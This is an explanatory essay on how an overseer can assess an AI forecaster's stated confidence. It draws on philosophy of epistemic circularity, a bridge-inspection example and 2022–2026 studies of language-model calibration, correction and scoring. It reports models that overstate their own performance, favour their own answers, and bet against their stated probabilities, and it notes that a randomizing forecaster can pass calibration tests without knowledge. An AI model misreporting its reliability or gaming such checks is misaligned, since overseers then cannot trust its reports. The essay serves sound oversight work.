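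A refusal can tell her much more. Suppose good systems refuse to vouch for themselves 1% of the time and bad ones 9% of the time, so that the overall rate of vouching is still 95%. A refusal is then nine times as likely from a bad system, and it lowers her belief from 50% to 10%. A yes raises it to only 52.1%. These two numbers have to balance, because the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each, must equal her present one:

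$$0.95 \times 52.1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 50\%$$

An answer that she was almost sure to get can't move her far in either direction, while a rare one can.

She should still find out why the system refused. If a filter blocks one such answer in 20 at random, good and bad systems refuse equally often, so a refusal shouldn't change her belief that the system is good. But better systems may be more likely to admit doubts. If good systems refused 9% of the time and bad ones 1%, a refusal would raise her belief to 90%. To tell these cases apart, she needs to see how systems with known records answer the question.

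### Knights and fools

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say he was honest whether or not he was. Barnett (2013), in *What’s the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calls such a claim self-verifying testimony and works out when it carries information.

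In one of his examples, Carol visits an island where everyone is either a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who answers at random. She meets a man who is equally likely to be either and asks whether he is a knight. He says yes. A knight would always say yes and a fool would say yes half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and her credence that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

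Carol also asks him about a second islander, who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. He says that this one is a knight too, and she should have a credence of 3/4 in that. She should believe him less about himself, even though he is just as reliable about himself as he is about other people. Barnett's explanation is that a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, whereas a fool who is wrong about someone else may be calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool. False claims to be a knight oneself are therefore especially common.

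Carol learns something only because half the fools say no. If every fool said yes, her credence would stay at 1/2. A coherent system approves of its own probabilities even when its forecasts are bad, so its approval is not evidence that they are good.

The problem is worse if the island also has knaves, who always answer wrongly. Suppose the man is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave. Knights and knaves both say they are knights, so if he says so, Carol should put 40% on knight, 40% on knave and 20% on fool. She still expects his next answer to be right half the time, as she did before she asked.

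The philosopher Keith DeRose has defended this kind of check in the case of Descartes, who used reason to show that reason can be trusted. DeRose argues that using a faculty can sometimes reveal that it is unreliable, so finding that reason supports itself has some value. Barnett replies that such support is often too weak to justify belief. It also doesn't help with Descartes's worry that a demon had designed his reason to mislead him, because a faculty designed that way would support itself too.

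### Marking a source with its own answers

A person can also reason in a circle without asking the source about itself. Jonathan Vogel described the best-known case in 2000, and Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells it. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, though she has no reason to think it works. One day it reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same every day for weeks, whatever the reading, and never looks in the tank. She then infers that the gauge is reliable from her long list of occasions when it was right.

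A broken gauge would have produced the same list, and almost all philosophers think something is wrong with this kind of reasoning, which they call bootstrapping.

In Barnett's version, the gauge has five possible readings and Roxanne looks at it on ten days. A gauge that gave random readings would be right all ten times about once in ten million trials, so if Roxanne had compared each reading with a dipstick, ten matches would have been overwhelming evidence against a random gauge. She had no dipstick and was checking the gauge against itself, so the matches were guaranteed whether or not it worked, and their likelihood ratio is 1.

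The head of maintenance would be bootstrapping if the inspections were late and she filled in the missing results from Gantry's forecasts. Nine-tenths of 50 is 45, so she would record 45 "passes", and the formula above would give 336 to 1 in favor of Gantry. Nobody is likely to do this openly, but a department might let Gantry judge from photographs which bridges had passed. If Gantry misses the same kind of crack when it forecasts and when it judges the photographs, its score will be too high.

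Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes the gauge. In his view, people should trust a source only as far as its expected reliability, the average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by how probable each one is. He gives the example of Charles, who knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. Charles should be 97.5% confident in each reading. If he becomes certain of each reading instead, after 100 days he will have a record of 100 correct readings and will conclude that the barometer is perfect. So bootstrapping can mislead even someone who started out knowing that the instrument was good.

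The head of maintenance can use the same averaging to interpret Gantry's forecasts before any inspections. She thinks the true pass rate is equally likely to be 90% or 70%, so she should read each "90%" as 80%. Reading it as 90% would assume that the true rate is 90%, which is what she is trying to find out.

### Investigations that cannot go badly

According to Titelbaum, one problem with Roxanne's procedure is that it would be what he calls a no-lose investigation. In such an investigation, the investigator starts with no justification for a claim, knows that the investigation will not give her justification for rejecting it, and knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will give her justification for believing it. He argues that a correct theory of justification will never allow all three conditions to hold together, except in some odd cases, such as ones involving memory loss.

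He illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumor that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to spend the evening describing his conquests. The stories must be true if the rumor is true, and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester really is a ladies' man, and everything he says is true. Yet the king should be no more convinced at the end than at the beginning, because he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

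Vogel had already doubted this kind of objection to bootstrapping. He argued that he is conscious and that whatever process leads him to believe this is surely reliable, even though it could never lead him to believe that he isn't. Titelbaum answers that this process doesn't meet the first of Titelbaum's conditions, because there is never a time when Vogel can investigate whether he is conscious but has no justification for thinking that he is.

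Titelbaum traces the idea that a test must be able to go badly to Karl Popper's view that a theory can be tested only if it can be falsified, and further back to Francis Bacon. The idea also follows from the balancing rule, for both Carol and the head of maintenance, because if one possible answer would raise a coherent person's credence, another must lower it. The head of maintenance could gain her 2.6 points only because the system had some chance of refusing.

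### Whether a check can avoid the circle

Some philosophers think bootstrapping is less bad than it looks. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, at least when the believer has no particular reason to doubt it. On this view, Roxanne is justified in believing what a working gauge reads even if she has never tested it. Each of her later steps seems reliable too, so a reliabilist can't easily deny that she ends up justified in believing the gauge is reliable.

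William Alston, who gave epistemic circularity its name, argued that people can't avoid it. Anyone who tries to show that the senses are reliable eventually has to use them, and the same is true of memory and reasoning. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, was still mostly optimistic. He thought that if perception is in fact reliable, its own track record can justify us in believing that it is.

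The alternative, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they rely on it, is also unattractive. To learn that the source is reliable, they have to know that some of its answers are true, and for that they need either the same source or another one, which they would have to check first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the ancient problem of the criterion and concludes that it has no fully satisfactory solution.

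But, more importantly for an overseer, Alston conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could make the same argument, that if crystal balls are reliable, their own track record can show it. He compared offering such an argument to giving someone "a stone instead of bread", because people who ask about reliability want to tell the sources they can trust from the ones they can't.

A reliabilist can also reject bootstrapping outright. In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen defends the reply that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process, because people who use it will approve any gauge, good or bad. Vogel had objected that the same reasoning counts as reliable or unreliable depending on how broadly one describes it. Briesen agrees that this is a problem, but points out that reliabilists already have it with every other belief.

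The head of maintenance doesn't need to settle this philosophical dispute, because Gantry isn't one of her basic faculties. She couldn't test her eyesight without relying on at least one of her senses, but she can test Gantry without relying on it, by sending someone to look at the bridges. She has to trust her eyes when she reads the inspection reports, but that doesn't favor either of her hypotheses, since her eyes work equally well whether Gantry's figures are good or bad.

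The inspectors don't have to be perfect either. Suppose they misjudge one in 20 sound bridges and one in 20 unsound ones. Then about 86% of bridges will pass if 90% are sound, and about 68% will pass if 70% are sound. A report of 43 passes in 50 would still favor the 90% hypothesis over the 70% one by about 75 to 1.

She does need the check to be independent. Titelbaum complains that writers on bootstrapping say very little about what independence means. Here, a check is independent if Gantry's forecast has no influence on the verdict, so that the two agree only when the forecast matches the state of the bridge. Even an inspector who has excellent eyesight and visits every bridge is no better than Roxanne without a dipstick if he reads the forecasts beforehand and passes whatever Gantry rated highly.

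Dawid thought his theorem would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program tuned on one set of patients and applied to new ones. People use such a program only while it seems to be working and never regard it as infallible, so its certainty about itself doesn't cause them problems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is more about an AI's values and conduct than its probabilities, similarly ties trust in a system's judgment to direct checks, a track record or both.

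The head of maintenance can treat Gantry as Dawid describes if she records its forecasts and whether the bridges passed. If only 36 of the 50 pass, she can correct its figures or look for another system, with or without Gantry's approval.

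## What a language model's stated confidence does show

Dawid's theorem is about a coherent forecaster with one credence for each claim, a description that doesn't quite fit real language models. The probability a model gives for an answer can change with the wording of the request, and some models bet against a probability they have just stated. No theorem establishes how much an overseer can learn from such a model's self-reports, so researchers have tried to find out by experiment.

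### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number, such as a percentage, along with its answer. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. The method works with any model that accepts typed questions.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to look at its token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Suppose Gantry has to reply "pass" or "fail", and it gives "pass" a probability of 0.72, "fail" 0.08 and all other tokens the remaining 0.20. Its confidence in "pass" is then 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. This works less well when the model answers in its own words, because a true answer can be phrased in many ways and each phrasing may have a low probability. Many companies also don't let customers see the token probabilities.

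Researchers can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten replies are "pass", the confidence is 90%.

Finally, they can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues made this method well known in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where they called the resulting probability P(True). According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that larger models could assess their own answers usefully if the question came in the right format. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a newer version. They ask the model whether its answer is correct, allow only "Yes" or "No", and calculate

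$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Researchers test all four methods by giving the model questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with its results. They usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, for which they sort the answers into about ten groups by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.10 means the confidence is off by about ten percentage points on average.

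Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven sets of questions. They measured confidence using "Yes" and "No" when the model wrote its own answer, and token probabilities when it picked from a list. The models' average AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.81, so their confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However, that confidence was not accurate as a probability, with average calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.26.

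### No method wins everywhere

In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three of the methods on 99 trivia questions. They used two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The bottom row of this table gives the scores of a program that assigns the model's overall accuracy to every answer:

| Method | AUROC, DeepSeek | Brier score, DeepSeek | AUROC, Sonnet | Brier score, Sonnet |
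|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three more replies | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.074 |

The stated numbers did very well. P(True) ranked DeepSeek's answers nearly as well as the stated numbers did, but it averaged only 78% even though 91% of the answers were right. Its Brier score was worse than that of the program with no information about individual answers. Agreement was the weakest guide to which answers were wrong. All three extra replies repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, presumably because they came from the same model and shared its misconceptions.

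With so few errors, small differences in the table mean little. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so one could move the score by up to 0.11.

Meyer and colleagues also reworded their questions about the same answers without changing the meaning. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and for between 4% and 9% of the answers it crossed 80%. If the head of maintenance sent a crew to every bridge below 80%, rewording her question could change where the crew went.

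Marking errors also affected the results, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. An automatic check against the answer key had marked seven right answers wrong, for example because a model wrote "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell".

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross compared measures of confidence in 23 versions of open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten replies, then verbal hedges such as "probably", which the researchers converted into probabilities using native speakers' judgments. Stated numbers were the worst calibrated, and the models favored multiples of five.

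The models' stated confidence was sometimes incoherent. With four options, some models gave the one they picked less than 25% confidence. If the four probabilities sum to 1, the largest must be at least 25%.

Calibration was better in English than in the other languages, although the difference between English and French was not statistically significant. Calibration still differed by language after the researchers accounted for the models' lower accuracy outside English.

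Which measure of confidence is best calibrated depends on the task. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let some of the models reply freely, token probabilities had a larger calibration error (0.54) than verbal hedges (0.49). *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) had language models grade answers and found that stated confidence was the best calibrated, with an average error of 0.17, against 0.23 for agreement and 0.24 for token probabilities. An overseer should therefore try several methods on her own kind of question rather than choose one from a published ranking.

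### When the number hardly varies

Stated confidence is least informative when it is almost always the same. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven small models trained to follow instructions, each with three to nine billion parameters (the numbers set by training). Each model answered 524 trivia questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models gave ratings of 95 or more on 91.7% of the questions, although they got only 59% to 76% right. Two models never gave a rating below 50.

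The AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and those small advantages over chance came from the few answers with lower stated confidence. The models did worse when asked for one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and five of the seven then got fewer than 5% of the questions right.

These models may still have contained better information about whether their answers were right than their stated confidence showed. In a second study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was right, based on the model's internal activity. The classifier's AUROC was 0.81, against 0.55 for the model's stated confidence. But the classifier was trained on answers Cacioli had already marked, so this method too required an outside check.

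Models that reason at length before answering can have the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled three such models' replies to a large set of mathematics questions, ten per question. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a stated confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered on a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. Training can reduce this overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cut one model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 by rewarding confidence in right answers and penalizing it in wrong ones.

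Some larger models do much better without special training by the tester. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations or puzzles about moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for facts the model could not know, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

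Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored about the same, 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of the newest models in the test, so an overseer can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

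Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic questions, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

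Michael and colleagues wrote a test to separate difficulty from subject matter. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the correct probability was under 10%. The average calibration error was 0.04 for five reasoning models and 0.15 for six ordinary chat models.

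An overseer who knew only the overall nine-point gap might subtract nine points from every figure. That would make the figures for easy questions less accurate and lower the hard ones by far too little.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A person's bets are one traditional measure of what they believe. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for probabilities of future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's odds, gave it an imaginary $100, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

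Suppose Gantry puts 80% on an event and the market puts 60% on it. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents and is worth 80 cents by Gantry's figures, so Gantry should buy it. If Gantry instead spends $100 on tickets against the event, at 40 cents each, it gets 250 tickets worth 20 cents each by its own figures, for an expected loss of $50.

Models often bet against their own stated probabilities. No model, in any version of the experiment, bet on the side its probability favored more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. Six of the seven models had consistently picked the right side in a practice round with a fair coin, so most could do the task. Seeing the market's odds may have changed the models' estimates, but moving an estimate partway toward the market's would shrink a bet without reversing it.

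In another experiment, the models could answer a trivia question or use a search tool that they were told was reliable. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some models, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. Across the whole study, better-calibrated models behaved only slightly more consistently. These are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

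There is better evidence that confidence affects whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues first gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with an option to decline. The model declined 57%, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted these refusals about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

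To test whether confidence affects a model's decision to decline a question, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference between its activity on 25 questions where its confidence was high and 25 where it was low, and used this as a direction to add or subtract while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model declined 28.2% of the questions without intervention, 66.5% when pushed toward low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed toward high confidence. Shifts of confidence between the answers and the option to decline accounted for about two-thirds of the effect.

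In all four models analyzed, stated confidence helped predict refusals even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. This suggests that stated confidence reflects something that affects the model's behavior. However, it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence can control whether a model answers a question even if it is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. The token-based confidence of Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of only 0.62 on these questions. When the researchers raised the model's confidence, it answered many more questions but got 54% of them right, compared with 59% when they lowered it. An overseer who learns that a system declines to answer when it is unsure therefore still has to measure how often its confident answers are wrong.

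### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the source

These results are compatible with the argument that a system's approval of itself is not evidence. They mostly concern a model's confidence in individual answers, which can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Gantry's rival, for example, gave 70% to three of the five bad bridges and seven of the 45 sound ones, and 95% to the rest. The likelihood ratio of a 70% figure is (3/5)/(7/45), or about 3.9 in favor of failure. If the rival also printed "You can trust my figures" under every forecast, that sentence would be as likely to appear for a bad bridge as for a sound one, so its likelihood ratio would be 1.

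The head of maintenance needed the inspection results to calculate the 3.9. A program that gave 70% to ten bridges at random would print the same two percentages just as often, and it could print the same sentence under each. Similarly, all the models in the *ConfidenceBench* test stated their confidence on the same scale, and the testers needed the answer key to find that some of the figures were worse than random guessing.

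Real models might differ in their general self-assessments, and those assessments could in principle match how well they have performed. A study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, described in Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, comes close to testing this. The researchers asked people and four chatbots to predict their performance on tasks such as trivia and identifying sketches, then to estimate afterwards how well they had done. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. People tended to lower their estimates after doing badly, but the chatbots often didn't, and sometimes raised theirs.

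Gemini predicted that it would identify about ten of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. That estimate was higher than ChatGPT-4's actual score of 12.5. The researchers collected their data over two years using successive versions of the chatbots, and current models may do better.

A model's confidence can be good on individual questions and still be a poor guide to which kinds of task the model does well. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) used models' average confidence to rank their performance on seven kinds of multiple-choice task. Qwen3-4B had better calibration and discrimination on individual questions than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but its confidence ranked the tasks less accurately. Marking a small set of questions also gave estimates of accuracy on each task, which improved as the set grew.

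Models may also be more confident in an answer because it is their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models identical answers, sometimes presented as the model's own and sometimes as a user's. The models were up to 26% more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence, but someone still has to check how accurate the lower figures are.

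### Correcting the figures from outside

Once an overseer has enough answered questions, she can translate the system's figures into better ones without its agreement. Suppose that a newer version of Gantry varies its forecasts and that inspectors have visited 200 of the bridges:

| Gantry's figure | Bridges | Passed | Share that passed | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 83% |
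| 90% | 70 | 49 | 70% | 73% |
| 70% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 48% |

She could simply replace each figure with the share that passed. But each share comes from a limited number of bridges, and she would have no correction for a figure that Gantry hadn't used before. A common solution, called Platt scaling, is to fit a smooth curve:

$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here *p* is the stated probability and *p̂* is the corrected one. A standard statistical program finds the *a* and *b* that best fit the results. For these bridges, *a* is about 0.79 and *b* about −0.74, which gives the last column of the table. If Gantry gives a new bridge 80%, she should read it as 59%.

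Gantry's original figures have a Brier score of 0.215, slightly worse than the 0.206 she would get by giving every bridge the overall pass rate of 71%. The corrected figures score 0.188. So the original figures contained useful information about individual bridges, but Gantry's overconfidence more than canceled the benefit. She should confirm the improvement on bridges that she didn't use to fit the curve, because a curve tends to look better on the data it was fitted to.

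The same correction helps real models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models by 0.077 to 0.102 but hardly changed how well their confidence ranked the cases.

This kind of correction can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the answers stay in the same order as long as the curve keeps rising. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) fitted curves for 11 small models, using 200 answered questions for each of two tasks. On school science questions, the calibration error of the smallest Gemma model fell from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model was right only about a quarter of the time, and its AUROC was still 0.52, so its corrected confidence, though well calibrated, gave users almost no help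 in finding its right answers.

Another method, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps that never go down. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that it often reduced calibration error the most. But it can give the same corrected confidence to answers that started with different levels. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of about 20 distinct confidence levels to five, which loses some of the ranking.

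Two hundred questions are enough to roughly correct a model's stated confidence but may be too few to guarantee a limit on its error rate. Shen looked for a confidence level above which each model could answer without human review, requiring 95% certainty that no more than 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task qualified. None qualified when the limit was 10%. One model got only about 8% of the science questions wrong, but with so few questions, the test couldn't rule out a true error rate above 10%.

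### Checking for drift

A correction may stop working when the questions change. Shen also tried a simpler correction with one adjustable number, and the best setting for Qwen2.5-7B depended heavily on the task. The best setting for school science would leave a stated 95% at 95%, while the best setting for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, would lower it to 58%.

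Evidence is mixed on whether a correction fitted to one task works on another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that corrections could transfer better in one direction than the other, both between sets of mathematics questions and between models. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) moved corrections from school word problems to competition mathematics. For one of its two models, an existing correction method did worse than leaving the confidence scores alone. But *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used Platt scaling on three sets of questions and found improvements for every combination of source and target. Some transferred corrections did better than ones fitted to the target questions.

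The head of maintenance should therefore keep collecting results after fitting her curve. The curve turns Gantry's 90% into 73%, so she should expect 36 or 37 of the next 50 bridges that Gantry puts at 90% to pass. If the correction still holds and the results are independent, there is only about a 1 in 40 chance that fewer than 30 or more than 43 will pass. A count outside that range is a good reason to fit the curve again.

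She shouldn't wait for such a result if she already knows something has changed. If the supplier replaces the model, the department starts writing its questions in another language, or Gantry begins forecasting tunnels, she needs a new set of inspected cases. She should run a check even if only the wording of the question changes. Until she has the new results, she can only guess whether the old curve applies to the new figures.

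## Scoring the forecasts

Every batch of inspection results gives the head of maintenance more forecasts to score. The Brier score is a good default. If a rare, confident mistake could be disastrous, she should also use the logarithmic score, which penalizes such mistakes much more heavily. She shouldn't choose a system for its calibration alone, because a system can be calibrated without using any information about individual bridges.

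### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule sets a penalty *S*(*q*, *o*) for reporting the probability *q* when the outcome is *o*, which is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. A forecaster whose real credence is *p* expects a penalty of

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

The rule is proper if, for every *p*, reporting *q* = *p* minimizes the expected penalty. It is strictly proper if *q* = *p* is the only report that does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

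Suppose the head of maintenance scored Gantry by counting how often it was on the right side of 50%. If Gantry's credence in a pass is 70%, its expected error rate is 30% whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, so it gives Gantry no reason to report 70% rather than 51% or 99%. Scoring by plain distance from the truth isn't even proper, as Christensen's coin example showed.

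The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which has a penalty of −ln *q* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. The expected penalty is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Its slope as *q* changes is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

### Brier or logarithmic

The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong:

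| Probability given to a false claim | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Suppose one in 100 bridges of a certain type fails, and Gantry gives each a 99.9% chance of passing instead of 99%. It underestimates the risk of failure tenfold, but on average this adds only 0.00008 to its Brier score, the same as reporting 50.9% for bridges that pass half the time. Under the logarithmic score, the average penalty for the first mistake is about 87 times as large as for the second.

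*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) connects the logarithmic score to gambling through the Kelly rule, a formula for making a gambler's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. At even odds, a gambler with a credence *p* above 50% should bet a fraction 2*p* − 1 of their money. With a credence of 99.9%, they bet 99.8% of it and have 0.2% left if they lose. With a credence of 100%, they bet everything. The logarithm of the factor by which their money grows or shrinks is the difference between their logarithmic score and that of someone who said 50%. This makes the logarithmic score a natural choice for an overseer who will risk more when the system is more confident.

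The forecasting site Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule. Metaculus says it chose the rule because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and one of the site's main goals is to forecast rare, important events. However, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. An overseer can avoid this by limiting every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it, which caps the penalty at 6.9. She should announce the limits beforehand, since they affect the penalty for a confident mistake.

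Clerical errors matter more under the logarithmic score too. If Gantry gives a bridge a 99.9% chance of being sound and an inspector ticks the wrong box, Gantry gets a penalty of 6.9 even though the bridge is sound. The head of maintenance should therefore recheck the results that contribute most to the score, whichever system they count against.

### What calibration leaves out

Suppose the department tries two other systems, Forecaster A and Forecaster B, on 100 older bridges, 30 of which fail. Forecaster A gives every bridge a 30% chance of failing. Forecaster B gives 30 bridges a 90% chance, and 24 of them fail. It gives the other 70 a 5% chance, and six of them fail.

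A is perfectly calibrated, whereas B's 90% should have been 80% and its 5% should have been about 8.6%. Yet B has the better Brier score, about 0.107 against A's 0.21. If the department chose by calibration, it would buy the system that doesn't distinguish between bridges. Foster and Hart (2022) use a similar pair of weather forecasters in *Calibeating* to argue that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

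In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts. Put all forecasts with the same probability into one group. Let *fₖ* be the probability that group *k* shares, *nₖ* the number of forecasts in it, and *ōₖ* the share of them that came true. Let *ō* be the share that came true overall. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

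Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. For B it is 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.7 × (0.05 − 0.086)², or about 0.004. Resolution measures how well the forecaster sorts the cases into groups with different results, and higher is better. For B it is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.30)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.30)², or about 0.107. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them.

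| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| Forecaster B | 0.0039 | 0.1071 | 0.2100 | 0.1068 |

An overseer can fix poor reliability herself. If she reads B's 90% as 80% and its 5% as 8.6%, the Brier score on these bridges falls to 0.103. She can't do anything similar for A, because it put all the bridges in one group.

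The split can mislead when the groups are small. If a system never used the same figure twice, every group would contain one bridge, and the system would get the best possible resolution even if it had guessed. The usual remedy is to group nearby figures, such as everything from 80% to 90%, and wait until each group has a reasonable number of results. The parts then add up only approximately to the total score.

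How much miscalibration matters depends on what the overseer will do with the forecasts. Suppose a repair crew costs $20,000 per bridge and always prevents a failure that would cost $100,000. Suppose also that inspectors record each bridge's condition before any repair, so repairs can't change the results used to score the forecasts. Sending a crew is then worthwhile wherever the chance of failure is above 20%. An overseer who trusted A would spend $2 million sending crews to all 100 bridges, while one who trusted B would send 30 crews and suffer six failures, for a total of $1.2 million.

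If crews cost only $7,000, however, they are worth sending when the chance of failure is above 7%. Trusting A now costs $700,000, and trusting B costs $810,000. When B forecasts 5%, no crew is sent, although the true failure rate of 8.6% is high enough to justify one. Until someone corrects B's figures, following B therefore costs more than following A, despite B's much better Brier score.

Foster and Hart (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proper Calibeating*. Any decision of this kind defines a proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the cost of acting on the forecast. The miscalibration part of that score equals the extra cost of acting on the forecasts without correcting them. Here it is $110,000 over the 100 bridges. If the head of maintenance knows her costs, she can calculate this score in addition to the Brier score.

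### Passing a calibration test while knowing nothing

Oakes's inspector could ruin any system's calibration because he saw each forecast before he rigged the result. This fails if the system picks its forecast partly at random and the inspector has to set the result before seeing the forecast. A forecaster that randomizes in the right way will almost certainly be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Foster and Vohra first published this result in 1998 and explain it in *Calibration* (2011).

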